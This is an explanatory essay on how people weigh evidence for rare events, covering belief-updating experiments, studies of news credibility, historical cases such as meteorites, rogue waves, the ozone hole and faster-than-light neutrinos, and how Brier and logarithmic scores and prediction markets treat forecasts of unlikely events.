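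The betting data covered more than 5 million transactions on about 260,000 matches in five sports. Prices moved too much early in the matches, when events are weak evidence about the result, and mostly too little towards the end. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018 showed the same pattern, moving too much until about two weeks before the options expired. Market prices could swing too much for other reasons, including base-rate neglect, so the experiments are better evidence for the explanation. But the market data show that the pattern isn't confined to people answering puzzles for small rewards.

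#### What this implies for rare events

The model predicts that people discount evidence most when it is very strong, as it must be to make a rare event probable. The better smoke alarm, which rings falsely on 1 night in 100,000, has a likelihood ratio of 95,000, so a ring makes a fire about 90 per cent probable. Someone who followed the curve from the card experiment would treat the ratio as about 275 and put the probability at about 3 per cent.

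That figure extrapolates the curve far beyond the card experiments, where the strongest evidence had a likelihood ratio of 20 and the lowest prior was 1/4. The curve must also fail for some reports, since it implies that readers would give the announcement of ticket 3,714 only about a 6 per cent chance of being right, yet people believe printed lottery results without question. The discounting is more likely when people have to judge the strength of unfamiliar evidence for themselves than when they already trust the kind of source.

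Neglecting the base rate makes people doubt surprising news too little, and in the taxi problem this effect easily outweighs the opposite one. But in the card experiment with unequal priors, people gave the prior between 94 and 98 per cent of its proper weight. Even at 94 per cent, the error would not quite double the odds people give a 1 in 10,000 event, while the curve shrinks the alarm's likelihood ratio by a factor of about 345.

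Evidence for a rare event also tends to come from several reports. Augenblick and colleagues confirmed an older finding that people react less to several signals than to a single signal of the same total strength. When participants could buy information, they bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones. Someone who follows the news this way could read many rumours and still give too little weight to an official record.

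Some of this doubt may be reasonable. Under Bayes' rule, if a report becomes a thousand times rarer both when the event happens and when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio stays the same, and so does the posterior. Noor and Yang (2026) show in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* that someone who violates only this property is still reasoning correctly, but is unsure how the information arises.

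The original smoke alarm, with its likelihood ratio of 950, illustrates the effect of that uncertainty. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the alarm is faulty and rings at random on 1 night in 100, the ratio falls only to about 860. But if a working alarm rang a thousand times less often, with or without a fire, and a faulty one still rang on 1 night in 100, the ratio would fall to about 10, because a ring would be much more likely to come from a fault. So people who doubt a very unusual kind of report may have a sensible suspicion that something is wrong with the source.

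### When the pattern breaks

The rule about weak and strong evidence works best when evidence varies in only one way. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) argue that people can also overreact to strong evidence if they notice one of its features and neglect another.

Slides from an earlier stage of the project, *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (2025), describe the experiment, in which participants judged from a firm's profits whether it was good or bad. At some firms, a lucky month mostly carried over into the next, so even a large jump in profits was weak evidence of a good firm. Participants noticed the size of the jump but ignored the carry-over. They overreacted at those firms, and the larger the jump, the more they overreacted. When the researchers drew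 attention to the carry-over, participants took more account of it but became less sensitive to the size of the jump. Similarly, someone who notices how dramatic a video is, but not how easily it could have been faked, might overreact most to the most dramatic fakes.

Whether people underreact or overreact also depends on the type of question. Bastianello and Imas found that people mostly underreacted when inferring a firm's type and mostly overreacted when forecasting its profits. Carnegie Mellon University (2026), summarising a study by Fan, Liang and Peng, reports a similar difference between inference and forecasting. A reader might therefore be too slow to believe that a bank has failed and then, once convinced, too quick to expect other banks to fail.

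In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas predict that people overreact to surprising or noisy information and underreact to expected or precise information. Their experiments support these predictions. A reliable report of a rare event is both surprising and precise, so it isn't clear from this model whether people will overreact or underreact to it.

Most surprising news reaches people as a story, and correcting a false story doesn't always undo its effect on their beliefs. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) found that false numbers had little or no effect on people's beliefs, but false stories still had a substantial one.

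### Rare events people have lived with

In the taxi problem, people read the base rate as a number. In ordinary life they mostly learn base rates from experience, which may change how much weight they give them. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people who are told to start from 80 per cent may respond differently from people who have come to believe 80 per cent through experience.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared learning the odds from a description with learning them from experience. Some participants read a description of two options, such as 3 points for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 32 points. Others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each one as often as they liked to see how many points it gave, before making one choice that counted. The gamble was chosen by 48 per cent of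 people who read the description, but only 20 per cent of those who pressed the buttons. The second group acted as if the rare prize was less likely than it was.

The main reason is that people take small samples. Participants typically made about 15 draws, or seven or eight from each button. If a prize has a 10 per cent chance of appearing on each draw, 48 per cent of people who draw seven times will never see it. Everyone who read the description knew about the prize, and people generally give small stated probabilities more weight than they deserve.

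Wulff and colleagues (2018) later combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and confirmed that the gap exists and that small samples are its largest cause. But some of the gap remained even when people had seen the rare outcome about as often as its probability implied, so sampling can't be the whole explanation.

These studies measured choices between gambles, which is a different task from believing a report. Still, they suggest why the same person might dismiss one rare event and overestimate the chance of another. Someone who has lived by a river for 30 years without a flood may treat one as nearly impossible, as Hume's prince did with ice. If that person has never seen a shark but has read about many attacks, they may still treat the next report of an attack as quite likely to be true.

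### Judging real headlines

The largest body of evidence on actual news is a review by Pfänder and Altay, which combined 303 results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated the accuracy of true and false news items, usually from a headline. They rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

Pfänder and Altay compared how far people underrate true news with how far they overrate false news. For example, if true news averages 0.60 and false news 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, true items fall 0.40 short of a perfect rating of 1, and false items are 0.36 above a perfect rating of 0, so people lean slightly towards doubt. Across all the studies, this lean was small (*d* = 0.32). Where individual ratings were available, 59 per cent of people leaned towards doubt and 35 per cent towards belief.

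The doubt depended heavily on whether the news suited people's politics. People leaned strongly toward doubting news that went against their own side (*d* of about 0.58), but showed no clear lean either way on news that suited it. They told true news from false about equally well in both cases.

This doesn't show that people are too sceptical of surprising news. Pfänder and Altay did not sort the items by how surprising they were, and researchers chose which items to include. Most of the false items came from fact-checking sites, which may pick claims that are easy to recognise as false. Three papers instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them. In those studies, all from the United States, people were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards belief.

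The proportion of true stories also affects how many errors of each kind a reader makes. Suppose a reader rejects 30 per cent of true stories and accepts 20 per cent of false ones. In an experiment with 500 of each, the reader would wrongly reject 150 stories and wrongly accept 100. In a feed of 950 true stories and 50 false ones, the same reader would wrongly reject 285 and wrongly accept 10. Participants who guess that an experiment contains many fakes therefore have good reason to be suspicious, but the same suspicion would be excessive with an ordinary newspaper.

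### Do warnings make people doubt true news?

If people already lean towards doubt, teaching them to be suspicious could make things worse. Pfänder and Altay cite evidence that fact-checks, media literacy tips and educational games can all lower belief in true news as well as false news. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a reanalysis which found that players of such games became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false, and a later meta-analysis of this kind of training which did find some improvement.

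Guo and colleagues tried to teach people which claims to suspect without making them distrust everything. They analyzed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and identified 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as borrowing an expert's authority or appealing to fear. They turned these into a briefing, with a reminder that a claim isn't false just because it uses one of the strategies. In an experiment, 749 American adults received this briefing, one of three shorter ones, or none, and then rated 7 true and 13 false claims from 1 to 7.

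Belief in the true claims was almost the same in every group, at 5.08 to 5.09, and the results ruled out a change of more than 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. The full briefing widened the gap in belief between true and false claims by 0.23 points, but this could easily have been chance. The gap grew by 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics. That result is more convincing, although people reported their familiarity only after the briefing. AI wrote all the false claims, so the briefing might work differently on falsehoods written by people. More people dropped out of the groups that had to study the strategies, so those who stayed may have been more motivated.

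The reminder mattered for at least one language model. When Guo and colleagues taught Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the strategies, a list of warning signs, without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its average rating of false claims did not fall. With the reminder, its ratings of true claims rose and its ratings of false claims fell. Human participants' ratings of true claims did not drop when the reminder was left out.

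## Which real phenomena did scientists reject as too unlikely?

Scientists who hear of a new phenomenon may wait decades to find out whether they were right to doubt it, whereas psychologists who ask people about cabs and headlines already know the correct answers. Meteorites, giant ocean waves and the Antarctic ozone hole are all real, but the usual stories that experts dismissed them as too unlikely are only partly true. The reasoning went wrong at a different step each time.

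### Stones from the sky

On 13 September 1768, harvesters at Lucé in France heard thunderclaps and a loud hiss and saw a stone plunge into a field. They found it half-buried and too hot to pick up. The Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris asked three chemists, including the young Antoine Lavoisier, to examine a piece. The chemists concluded that the stone was sandstone rich in pyrite, an iron sulphide, and that lightning had melted its surface where it lay (Marvin, 2007, *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*).

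Educated people had two reasons to doubt that stones fell from the sky. First, Aristotle and Newton had both taught that space beyond the Moon contained no small bodies, so a stone had nowhere to come from. Second, people had for centuries treasured "thunderstones" that had supposedly fallen, and naturalists had shown that these were fossils, sharks' teeth and prehistoric axe heads. Old chronicles also described rains of milk and blood. A naturalist in 1768 therefore had good evidence that people often reported falling stones when none had fallen.

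This was reason enough to doubt one villager with an odd stone. But in July 1790 a fireball exploded over southern France, and stones fell on several villages around Barbotan. The naturalist Jean Saint-Amans, who thought the story absurd, demanded an official statement. To his surprise, a mayor and his deputy signed one stating that at least 300 citizens had seen the fall. He took it as more proof that country people were credulous. His friend Pierre Berthelon, who edited a scientific journal, lamented that a whole municipality had certified "a physically impossible phenomenon".

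The prior was too low, and that led to too low an estimate of the witnesses' reliability. Calling the fall physically impossible gave it a prior of zero, so no number of witnesses could have changed Berthelon's mind. Saint-Amans counted the event's improbability a second time, as evidence that the witnesses were unreliable. As with Henry's celebrity stories, a report can lower our trust in a witness and still be evidence for the event. Three hundred witnesses with stones to show should have been enough to prompt an investigation.

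Other sceptics did explain how the reports could have arisen without a fall. In 1796 the editors of the journal *La Décade* wrote that a fireball dazzles people, who run to where they think it landed. Anyone who then happens on a stone that is "a little bit black" assumes it has just fallen. This was a good argument, because it could account for hundreds of sincere witnesses at once. Anyone with a collection of the stones could also test it, because stones picked up by mistake should be ordinary local rocks and differ from place to place.

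The reported falls were strangely alike. Lavoisier's committee noticed that a second stone said to have fallen, in Normandy, resembled the one from Lucé, and concluded that lightning tends to strike rocks that contain pyrite. In 1794 Ernst Chladni, a physicist with a law degree, published a book arguing that stones and lumps of iron fall from space and cause fireballs on the way down. He had spent three weeks in a library collecting old reports, and thought that witnesses from different countries and centuries agreed too closely to be making it up. German reviewers objected that his evidence consisted of folk tales.

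More stones soon fell, near Siena in 1794 and in Yorkshire in 1795. Ron Westrum describes in *The Mechanism of Conviction* how Joseph Banks, president of the Royal Society, noticed that the Yorkshire stone looked like the ones from Siena and encouraged the chemist Edward Howard to investigate. In 1802 Howard and the mineralogist Jacques-Louis de Bournon published their analysis of four stones from Italy, England, Bohemia and India. All four had the same black crust and unusual minerals, contained grains of iron mixed with nickel, and were unlike any known rock in the Earth's crust.

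The French mineralogist Eugène Patrin objected that Howard had trusted "mere laborers", in Marvin's paraphrase. De Bournon replied that, whatever the social rank of the witnesses, chance could not explain why the same rare type of stone kept turning up where people had seen stones fall. Suppose that only one in 100 of the blackish stones a villager might pick up was of this type. If the first stone was of this type, the chance that the next three would match it is one in a million, however unreliable the villagers were. Lightning could also have explained the match if it turned pyrite into the same kind of stone everywhere, but pyrite deposits contain no nickel, and de Bournon asked how lightning could have put nickel in the stones.

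Saint-Amans read about this research in 1802 and remembered that the mayor's statement had come with a stone. He ran to his cabinet, found the stone, and saw that it matched. Patrin gave in too, partly because he had decided that falling stones supported his own theory of volcanoes.

On 26 April 1803 nearly 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy, and the French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. He took an indirect route and asked people along the way what they had heard and from which direction. His witnesses included coachmen, travellers and clergymen, according to Cambridge University Press' *Jean Baptiste Biot founder of the scientific study of meteorites* (2021). He also established that nobody in the area had owned such stones before the fall, and that the local mines and ironworks produced nothing similar. When he mapped where the stones had landed,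 they formed an ellipse about 10 kilometres long and 4 wide, lined up with the path of the fireball. People picking up ordinary dark stones would not have produced that pattern. Biot's report persuaded nearly all the remaining doubters.

Scientists accepted that stones fell from the sky long before they agreed on where the stones came from. Some thought the stones formed in the air, others thought volcanoes on the Moon threw them out, and the question stayed open until the 1950s. So the belief that space was empty had never been a good reason to deny the falls. The harvesters at Lucé could be right that a stone had come down in their field without knowing anything about space.

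Fear of ridicule also kept some evidence from being published. In 1755 Domenico Tata, later a professor in Naples, obtained a stone that five shepherds had seen fall, along with a notarised account. Friends warned him that scholars would ridicule him, and he did not publish the story until 1794. The lack of respectable reports was therefore weaker evidence against falling stones than it seemed, because the sceptics had helped to cause it.

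### Rogue waves

Sailors have long reported single waves far taller than the others in a storm. *Rogue waters* (2011) lists some of the forms these waves take, including walls of water, groups of three and deep "holes in the sea". It was reasonable to discount the heights sailors gave, since a frightened person on a rolling deck has no fixed point to measure from. A mathematical model also implied that the largest of these waves should almost never occur.

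The model treats a rough sea as a large number of small waves that cross at random. Usually they partly cancel out, but occasionally many crests arrive at the same spot together. Let Hs be the *significant wave height*, which is roughly the average height of the tallest third of the waves. The probability that any one wave is taller than h is then:

P(height > h) = exp(−2h²/Hs²)

Because h is squared, the probability falls quickly as h increases. About 1 wave in 3,000 should be more than twice the significant height, but only about 1 in 66 million should be more than three times the significant height.

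On 1 January 1995 an instrument on the Draupner platform in the North Sea recorded a wave 25.6 metres high from trough to crest, when the significant wave height was about 12 metres. *Rogue waves and analogies in optics and oceanography* (2019) explains that researchers trusted the measurement because it came from a long series of readings taken at short intervals. They could see the waves before and after it, which made a faulty reading much less likely. Systematic research on rogue waves began with this record.

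The Draupner wave was less improbable under the old model than people often suppose. It was a little over twice the significant height, and the formula gives any single wave about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that high. With a wave every 13 seconds, a storm that rough should produce one in about a day and a half. The chance of one occurring in any particular 20 minutes, the length of the published record, was still only about 1 per cent.

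The formula is least reliable for the largest waves. *Refraction of a Gaussian Seaway* (2008) says that observations suggest it significantly underestimates the number of freak waves. The paper's proposed explanation is that the sea can bend and focus waves, which makes some patches much rougher than average. If the significant height in 1 per cent of the sea is one and a half times what it is elsewhere, waves taller than the ordinary significant height become only about 2 per cent more common overall, which nobody would notice. But waves three times that height become about 220 times more common. A model can therefore fit almost every measured wave and still be badly wrong about how often the largest, most dangerous ones occur.

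Other researchers think the usual wave formula overestimates the chance of a rogue wave. In *Random walks across the sea* (2015), a model with only 12 crossing waves gives about 2 chances in a million that a wave will exceed 2.2 times the significant height, which agrees with 100,000 days of measurements. The usual formula gives about 1 in 16,000. Experts still disagree about the formula's errors and about what causes rogue waves, so the formula was never strong evidence against a sailor who reported an enormous wave. As with the model-error formula, the chance that the wave formula didn't apply to that patch of sea was far greater than 1 in 66 million.

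### The ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station at Halley Bay was thinning every spring. The amount in early spring had fallen by almost half in ten years, according to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*. NASA had been measuring ozone by satellite since 1970, so people wondered why it hadn't found the hole first. The popular explanation is that NASA's software had discarded the low readings as errors.

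Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to find out where this story came from. Richard McPeters, who led NASA's ozone processing team, told him that it began when a colleague who had not worked on the processing gave a wrong answer on television. McPeters said the satellite instrument took about 50 million measurements a year and some were bound to be bad. The software therefore flagged readings below 180 Dobson units (equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 millimetres thick) as doubtful, but did not delete them. Nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983.

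*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that NASA was about nine months behind with its data, so the team did not process the readings from October 1983 until June 1984. The number of flags then rose sharply. The team noticed within hours and looked for ground measurements for comparison. The only ones available came from the South Pole station, which had always been reliable, and they showed a normal 300 units. The operators there had used the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew that yet. The Halley Bay readings, which would have confirmed the satellite's, were not in the international archive.

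One wrong check can make a real event seem very unlikely, as some made-up figures show. Suppose the team thought the low readings were as likely to be real as not, and that the South Pole station made a mistake this large one season in 50. A normal reading from the station would then cut the probability that the hole was real from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. The team was right to hesitate and to keep looking. Correct readings from the South Pole arrived in October 1984 and agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, where it showed the first map of the hole.

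RealClimate (2017) calls the popular story "mostly true, but not quite". The software estimated ozone by comparison with standard profiles that ran from 200 to 650 units, so it couldn't handle values far outside that range. Much of the Antarctic data dropped out of the results until the team extended the method. There had also been earlier hints. In a letter printed as Physics Today's *Discovering the ozone hole*, a former member of the team remembers plotting in 1978 where the software had failed on data from 1970 and 1971. Most of the failures were over the Antarctic, and unreasonably low ozone was one of the possible causes. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to another NASA centre to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values at Halley Bay, but there is no sign that his question reached the people with the data.

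Bhartia and McPeters have reputations to defend, but the dated conference summary and the withdrawn South Pole figures support their account. Flagging outliers was sensible, because most extreme readings among 50 million will be mistakes, but someone has to check the flagged readings. Random errors should be scattered, so a sudden cluster in one region and season suggests a common cause, either a fault in the instrument or a real change. The scientists were slow to consider a real change partly because their models predicted a loss of only about 1 per cent per decade worldwide.

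### Faster-than-light neutrinos

In September 2011 OPERA, an experiment beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva seemed to be travelling faster than light. Neutrinos are particles that pass easily through rock, and these appeared to arrive about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. If this was right, something was wrong with Einstein's theory of relativity, which had passed a century of tests. Most physicists didn't believe the result, and they were correct.

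Scientists reasonably doubted OPERA's report of faster-than-light neutrinos, even though the result was far too large to be a statistical fluke. Statistical tests allow for random error, but a fault in the clocks would have shifted every measurement by the same amount. Suppose a physicist put the chance of relativity failing in this way at one in a million, and the chance of a hidden timing fault that would look the same at one in a thousand. The fault would then be 1,000 times as likely as the failure of relativity, however many neutrinos OPERA had timed.

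The OPERA team published the result and asked other physicists to help find the mistake. The first repeat, with shorter pulses of neutrinos, gave the same answer, but it used the same timing equipment, so a fault there would have affected both runs. A neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, provided a better check in late 2011, when it timed seven neutrinos from CERN and found all of them consistent with the speed of light (*Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos*, 2012).

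*Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) describes how the physicists found the fault. An 8.3-kilometre optical cable carried the time signal to the detector, and a bad connection at its end delayed the signal by 73 billionths of a second. A smaller error in one of the clocks partly cancelled this out. Other physicists tested the timing with muons, particles from cosmic rays, that passed through both OPERA and another detector nearby. Only about two a week did, so it took months to collect enough. A later revision of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (2011) reports that the muon data showed OPERA's timing had shifted in August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the cable. The team had collected all the surprising data between those dates. In May 2012 it measured the neutrinos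 again, and they arrived within about 3 billionths of a second of the expected time.

NASA's ozone team and the OPERA physicists each had a startling reading that a second instrument contradicted. The second instrument was wrong in NASA's case and right in OPERA's, but neither group could have worked this out from how surprising the reading was. They needed further checks that shared no equipment with the first ones.

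The doubt about OPERA was also useful because it led to tests that could have proved the doubters wrong. By contrast, no discovery in Siberia could have convinced Guillaume-Antoine DeLuc, a Genevan who rejected reports of falling stones, that a 1,600-pound lump of iron found there had fallen from the sky. He first said the iron came from an ancient volcano. Later he attributed it to a forgotten ironworks, and added that he would go back to the volcano if nobody ever found the ironworks.

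### The cases people remember

People retell the stories of meteorites and the ozone hole because the phenomena turned out to be real, so these stories can make experts seem wrong to reject strange reports more often than they are. Suppose that experts reject 1,000 startling claims, of which 10 are true. If writers retell all 10 of those cases but only 5 of the other 990, the experts will be wrong in two-thirds of the cases readers hear about, although they were wrong in only 1 per cent of all cases.

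The same history also includes reports that never gained acceptance. Marvin reproduces a table from 1803, the year of the L'Aigle fall, in which two French authors who accepted falling stones also listed falls of mercury, sulphur and sticky matter. Sea serpents had plenty of witnesses, but *Control of the Data* points out that nobody has a photograph or a carcass. More recently, some scientists argued that a meteorite from Mars contained traces of bacteria. The Vatican Observatory (2007) reported that hardly anyone else believed this, though nobody had fully explained the evidence.

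Hindsight also changes the stories that survive. Geophysical Institute's *Early UFO Skeptics* repeats the famous story that Thomas Jefferson, after a meteorite fall in Connecticut in 1807, said he would sooner believe that two Yankee professors would lie than that stones would fall from heaven. Marvin calls the story a fable. Two years before the supposed remark, Jefferson wrote that he could not say he either believed or disbelieved what he had read about such stones. The story of NASA's software was simplified in the same way. Both retellings turn caution or a bad check into closed-mindedness, which makes doubt look more foolish than it was.

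A collection of famous mistakes is not enough to estimate how often experts are wrong to doubt a claim. That requires recording many uncertain claims, and how probable people think each one is, before anyone knows which will turn out to be true.

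## What does a forecaster lose by always predicting that nothing will happen?

In forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, people commit to a probability before anyone knows the answer, which provides a record that the history of science lacks. On questions about rare events, someone who always answers "no" will be right nearly every time and may outscore people who try much harder.

### The guard and the rock

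In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a security guard at a pillow shop that hardly ever gets robbed. Every noise the guard checks turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but Alexander says a rock with the words "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" on it could replace him with no loss.

In another of Alexander's stories, a queen's island has a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest volcanologists sometimes tell her that the lava looks odd, and when nothing happens, she punishes them for the scare. Their rivals secretly consult a rock and always tell her that the volcano is not erupting. Someone who does this for 30 years has a 97 per cent chance of retiring with a perfect record. The rivals gradually win all the posts, and when the volcano erupts centuries later, no one gives a warning.

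Alexander thinks such experts do harm in two ways. Their employers pay for information and get none, and other people become too confident because they count the experts' agreement as extra evidence. Suppose an honest volcanologist would predict nine in ten eruptions and seldom raises a false alarm. If she says there will be no eruption, the odds of one fall by a factor of about ten. If two such volcanologists independently say so, the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. But an adviser with a rock would say "no eruption" whatever the lava looked like, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the risk stays at 1 in 1,000 however many of these advisers the queen consults.

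The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Rock is Strong* that Alexander misunderstands many of these jobs. A guard deters robbers and satisfies the insurance company just by being there. Mowshowitz also defends Alexander's doctor, who tells every patient that it's nothing. Over 40 years she might see 160,000 people and miss three cancers, one of which nobody could have cured. Saving the other two patients would mean investigating 80,000 people for each life saved, and needless tests and treatments also do harm.

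That defence works only if the doctor can't tell which patients are more likely to be ill. If a quick examination could narrow the 80,000 to a few hundred, the calculation would give a very different result. Mowshowitz's version of another story, about a weatherman who never forecasts hurricanes, depends on the same point. If other forecasters' warnings mean only a 2 per cent chance of a hurricane, he thinks the ships should sail. Under the threshold rule for medical decisions, cancelling would make sense only if losing the ships were more than 49 times as bad as a needless cancellation. If a warning meant a 20 per cent chance, anything more than 4 times as bad would be enough.

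Mowshowitz also doubts the figure of 99.9 per cent. To reach it, a professional sceptic would have to write a thousand columns and be wrong in only one. A sceptic might manage that by dismissing perpetual motion machines, but not by dismissing proposed Covid treatments. Yet 99.9 per cent can also be a terrible record. A former lifeguard who commented on the essay estimated that the chance of somebody drowning at any one glance at the pool was about 1 in 100,000. A lifeguard who never believed anyone was drowning would be right 99.999 per cent of the time while missing every drowning.

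### What the scores reward

Accuracy, in the sense of being on the right side of 50 per cent, doesn't show what is wrong with always predicting that nothing will happen. If an event has a 1 per cent chance, forecasts of 0, 1 and 40 per cent will all be "right" 99 times in 100. Alexander writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

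Forecasting tournaments therefore score the probability itself. The most common measure, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, then:

expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

No forecaster can avoid the term q(1 − q), because the event is uncertain. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for giving the wrong probability.

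The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is again better, and the unit is the nat:

expected logarithmic loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Under both scores, forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they really believe. But the two scores punish mistakes about rare events very differently. These are the expected results for an event with a true probability of 1 per cent:

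| Forecast | Accuracy | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.0100 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.0100 | 0.070 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 2% | 99% | 0.0100 | 0.059 |
| 5% | 99% | 0.0115 | 0.081 |

Forecasting 0 per cent when the true probability is 1 per cent worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0001. Forecasting 50 instead of 51 per cent worsens it by the same amount, because the penalty depends only on the difference between the forecast and the true probability. According to *Automated Oracle*, the gap between elite forecasters and the general public on one well-known benchmark is about 0.025, roughly 250 times as large.

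The logarithmic score depends on the ratio between the forecast and the true probability. If the true probability is 1 per cent, a forecast of 0.1 per cent is ten times too low, and its expected loss is 0.014 nats higher than that of the correct forecast. A forecast of 0 has an infinite expected loss, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Similarly, someone who bets all their money across the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign will lose all of it if an outcome they gave zero probability happens.

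Alexander's stories include a futurist who says that nothing ever changes and gets the best scores of all. Mowshowitz objects that his Brier score would "explode" the first time something did change. That would happen to a logarithmic score, but the worst possible Brier score on one question is 1, the total from four forecasts of 50 per cent. On events with a 1 per cent chance, the futurist would on average beat every rival who always said more than 2 per cent.

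Mowshowitz argues more convincingly that not all of the futurist's questions are so one-sided. If a change has a 20 per cent chance, a forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.20, which is worse than the 0.16 expected from a forecast of 20 per cent. It can also be hard to say which answer means "nothing happens". Mowshowitz asks what odds the rock would give that no country of at least five million people will become a dictatorship in the next ten years. Several countries that size have become dictatorships recently, so a decade with no new ones would itself be a change.

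Always saying "1 per cent" would fix the futurist's logarithmic score, but a useful forecaster also has to tell riskier cases from safer ones. Suppose ten eruptions happen in 1,000 years, and eight of them come in the 100 years when the lava looks odd. A volcanologist says 8 per cent in those years and 0.2 per cent in the rest. If only forecasts above 50 per cent count as predicting an eruption, the volcanologist is right 99 per cent of the time, the same as someone who always says nothing will happen. The volcanologist's Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.0094 instead of 0.0100. The volcanologist's logarithmic loss is 0.042, compared with 0.056 for someone who says 1 per cent every year. Yet islanders who evacuated whenever the forecast was 8 per cent would escape eight of the ten eruptions.

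### How long it takes to find out

Calibration takes even longer to show a problem. A forecaster who gives 1 per cent to 300 events, and is exactly right about each one, still has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none of them happen (0.99^300 = 0.049). As the rule of three implies, 300 questions on which nothing happened are barely enough to distinguish risks of 1 per cent from risks of zero.

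It is also hard to notice when the true risks are twice what the forecaster says. If the forecaster says 1 per cent and the true risk is 2 per cent, we should expect six events in 300 forecasts instead of three, but there is a 15 per cent chance of three or fewer. With 1,000 forecasts, we could conclude that the forecaster had understated the risks if 16 or more events happened. We would then be wrong about a well-calibrated forecaster about 5 per cent of the time, and catch the one who understated 2 per cent risks about 85 per cent of the time. Few people make 1,000 such forecasts and wait for the outcomes. These figures also assume that the events are independent, but one war or financial crisis can make many unlikely things happen together.

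Calibration charts can also hide errors. *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?*, an analysis of the forecasting site Metaculus, groups all forecasts from 0 to 5 per cent together. Suppose the true risk is always 2 per cent, but a forecaster says 0 for half the questions in that group and 4 per cent for the other half. The average forecast matches the frequency of the events, even though every forecast is wrong.

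### Do markets overprice long shots?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 3 cents implies a probability of about 3 per cent. Gamblers are said to overpay for bets on outsiders, a tendency economists call the *favourite–longshot bias*. If traders in prediction markets do the same, betting "no" on unlikely events should be profitable.

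Traders might leave such a mistake alone because the profit from betting against it is small. Suppose a contract costs 3 cents and the true chance is 1 per cent. Betting against it costs 97 cents and pays a dollar 99 per cent of the time, for an average profit of 2 cents, or about 2 per cent. If the question takes a year to settle, a savings account might pay more.

The largest recent study covers 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus over ten years. Its main finding, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), is that events given a probability of p per cent happened about p per cent of the time. An earlier version, *The knowability of the future*, adds that calibration was already good when little information was available. But the platforms consistently overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations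 and technology, and underestimated the chances of election events, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). So leaning towards the rule that nothing ever happens would have improved the crowd's forecasts about wars and new technology, but made its forecasts about elections worse.

Good calibration overall doesn't guarantee good calibration below 5 per cent, and the evidence on that range is contradictory. The Metaculus analysis found that the community gave too much probability to outcomes it considered nearly impossible, which is the traditional bias. The Stochastic Parrot's *Polymarket's longshots are underpriced, not overpriced* (2026), an automated analysis, found the opposite. It covered 1,024 Polymarket contracts priced below 10 cents one week before they closed. The average price implied a probability of 1.12 per cent, or 11 to 12 events,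 but 2.44 per cent of the events happened, or about 25. The gap also appeared in prices two weeks before closing but faded at 30 days.

Much of the Polymarket result could come from how the sample was chosen. It was drawn from the markets with the most trading, and a long shot that suddenly starts winning attracts a lot of trading. Choosing busy markets after the fact may therefore favor long shots that won. Several contracts can also depend on the same event, in which case the 1,024 contracts amount to fewer independent tests. The result is still a reason not to assume that cheap contracts are always overpriced.

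The mix of questions also matters. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that sport dominates trading on Kalshi, while 42.5 per cent of Polymarket's markets fall outside the usual categories and cover things like celebrities, product launches and memes. A bias on one platform need not appear on the other. The direction of the bias is also hard to predict from psychology, since people tend to overweight small probabilities that they read about and underweight those they learn from experience.

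### AI forecasters and rare events

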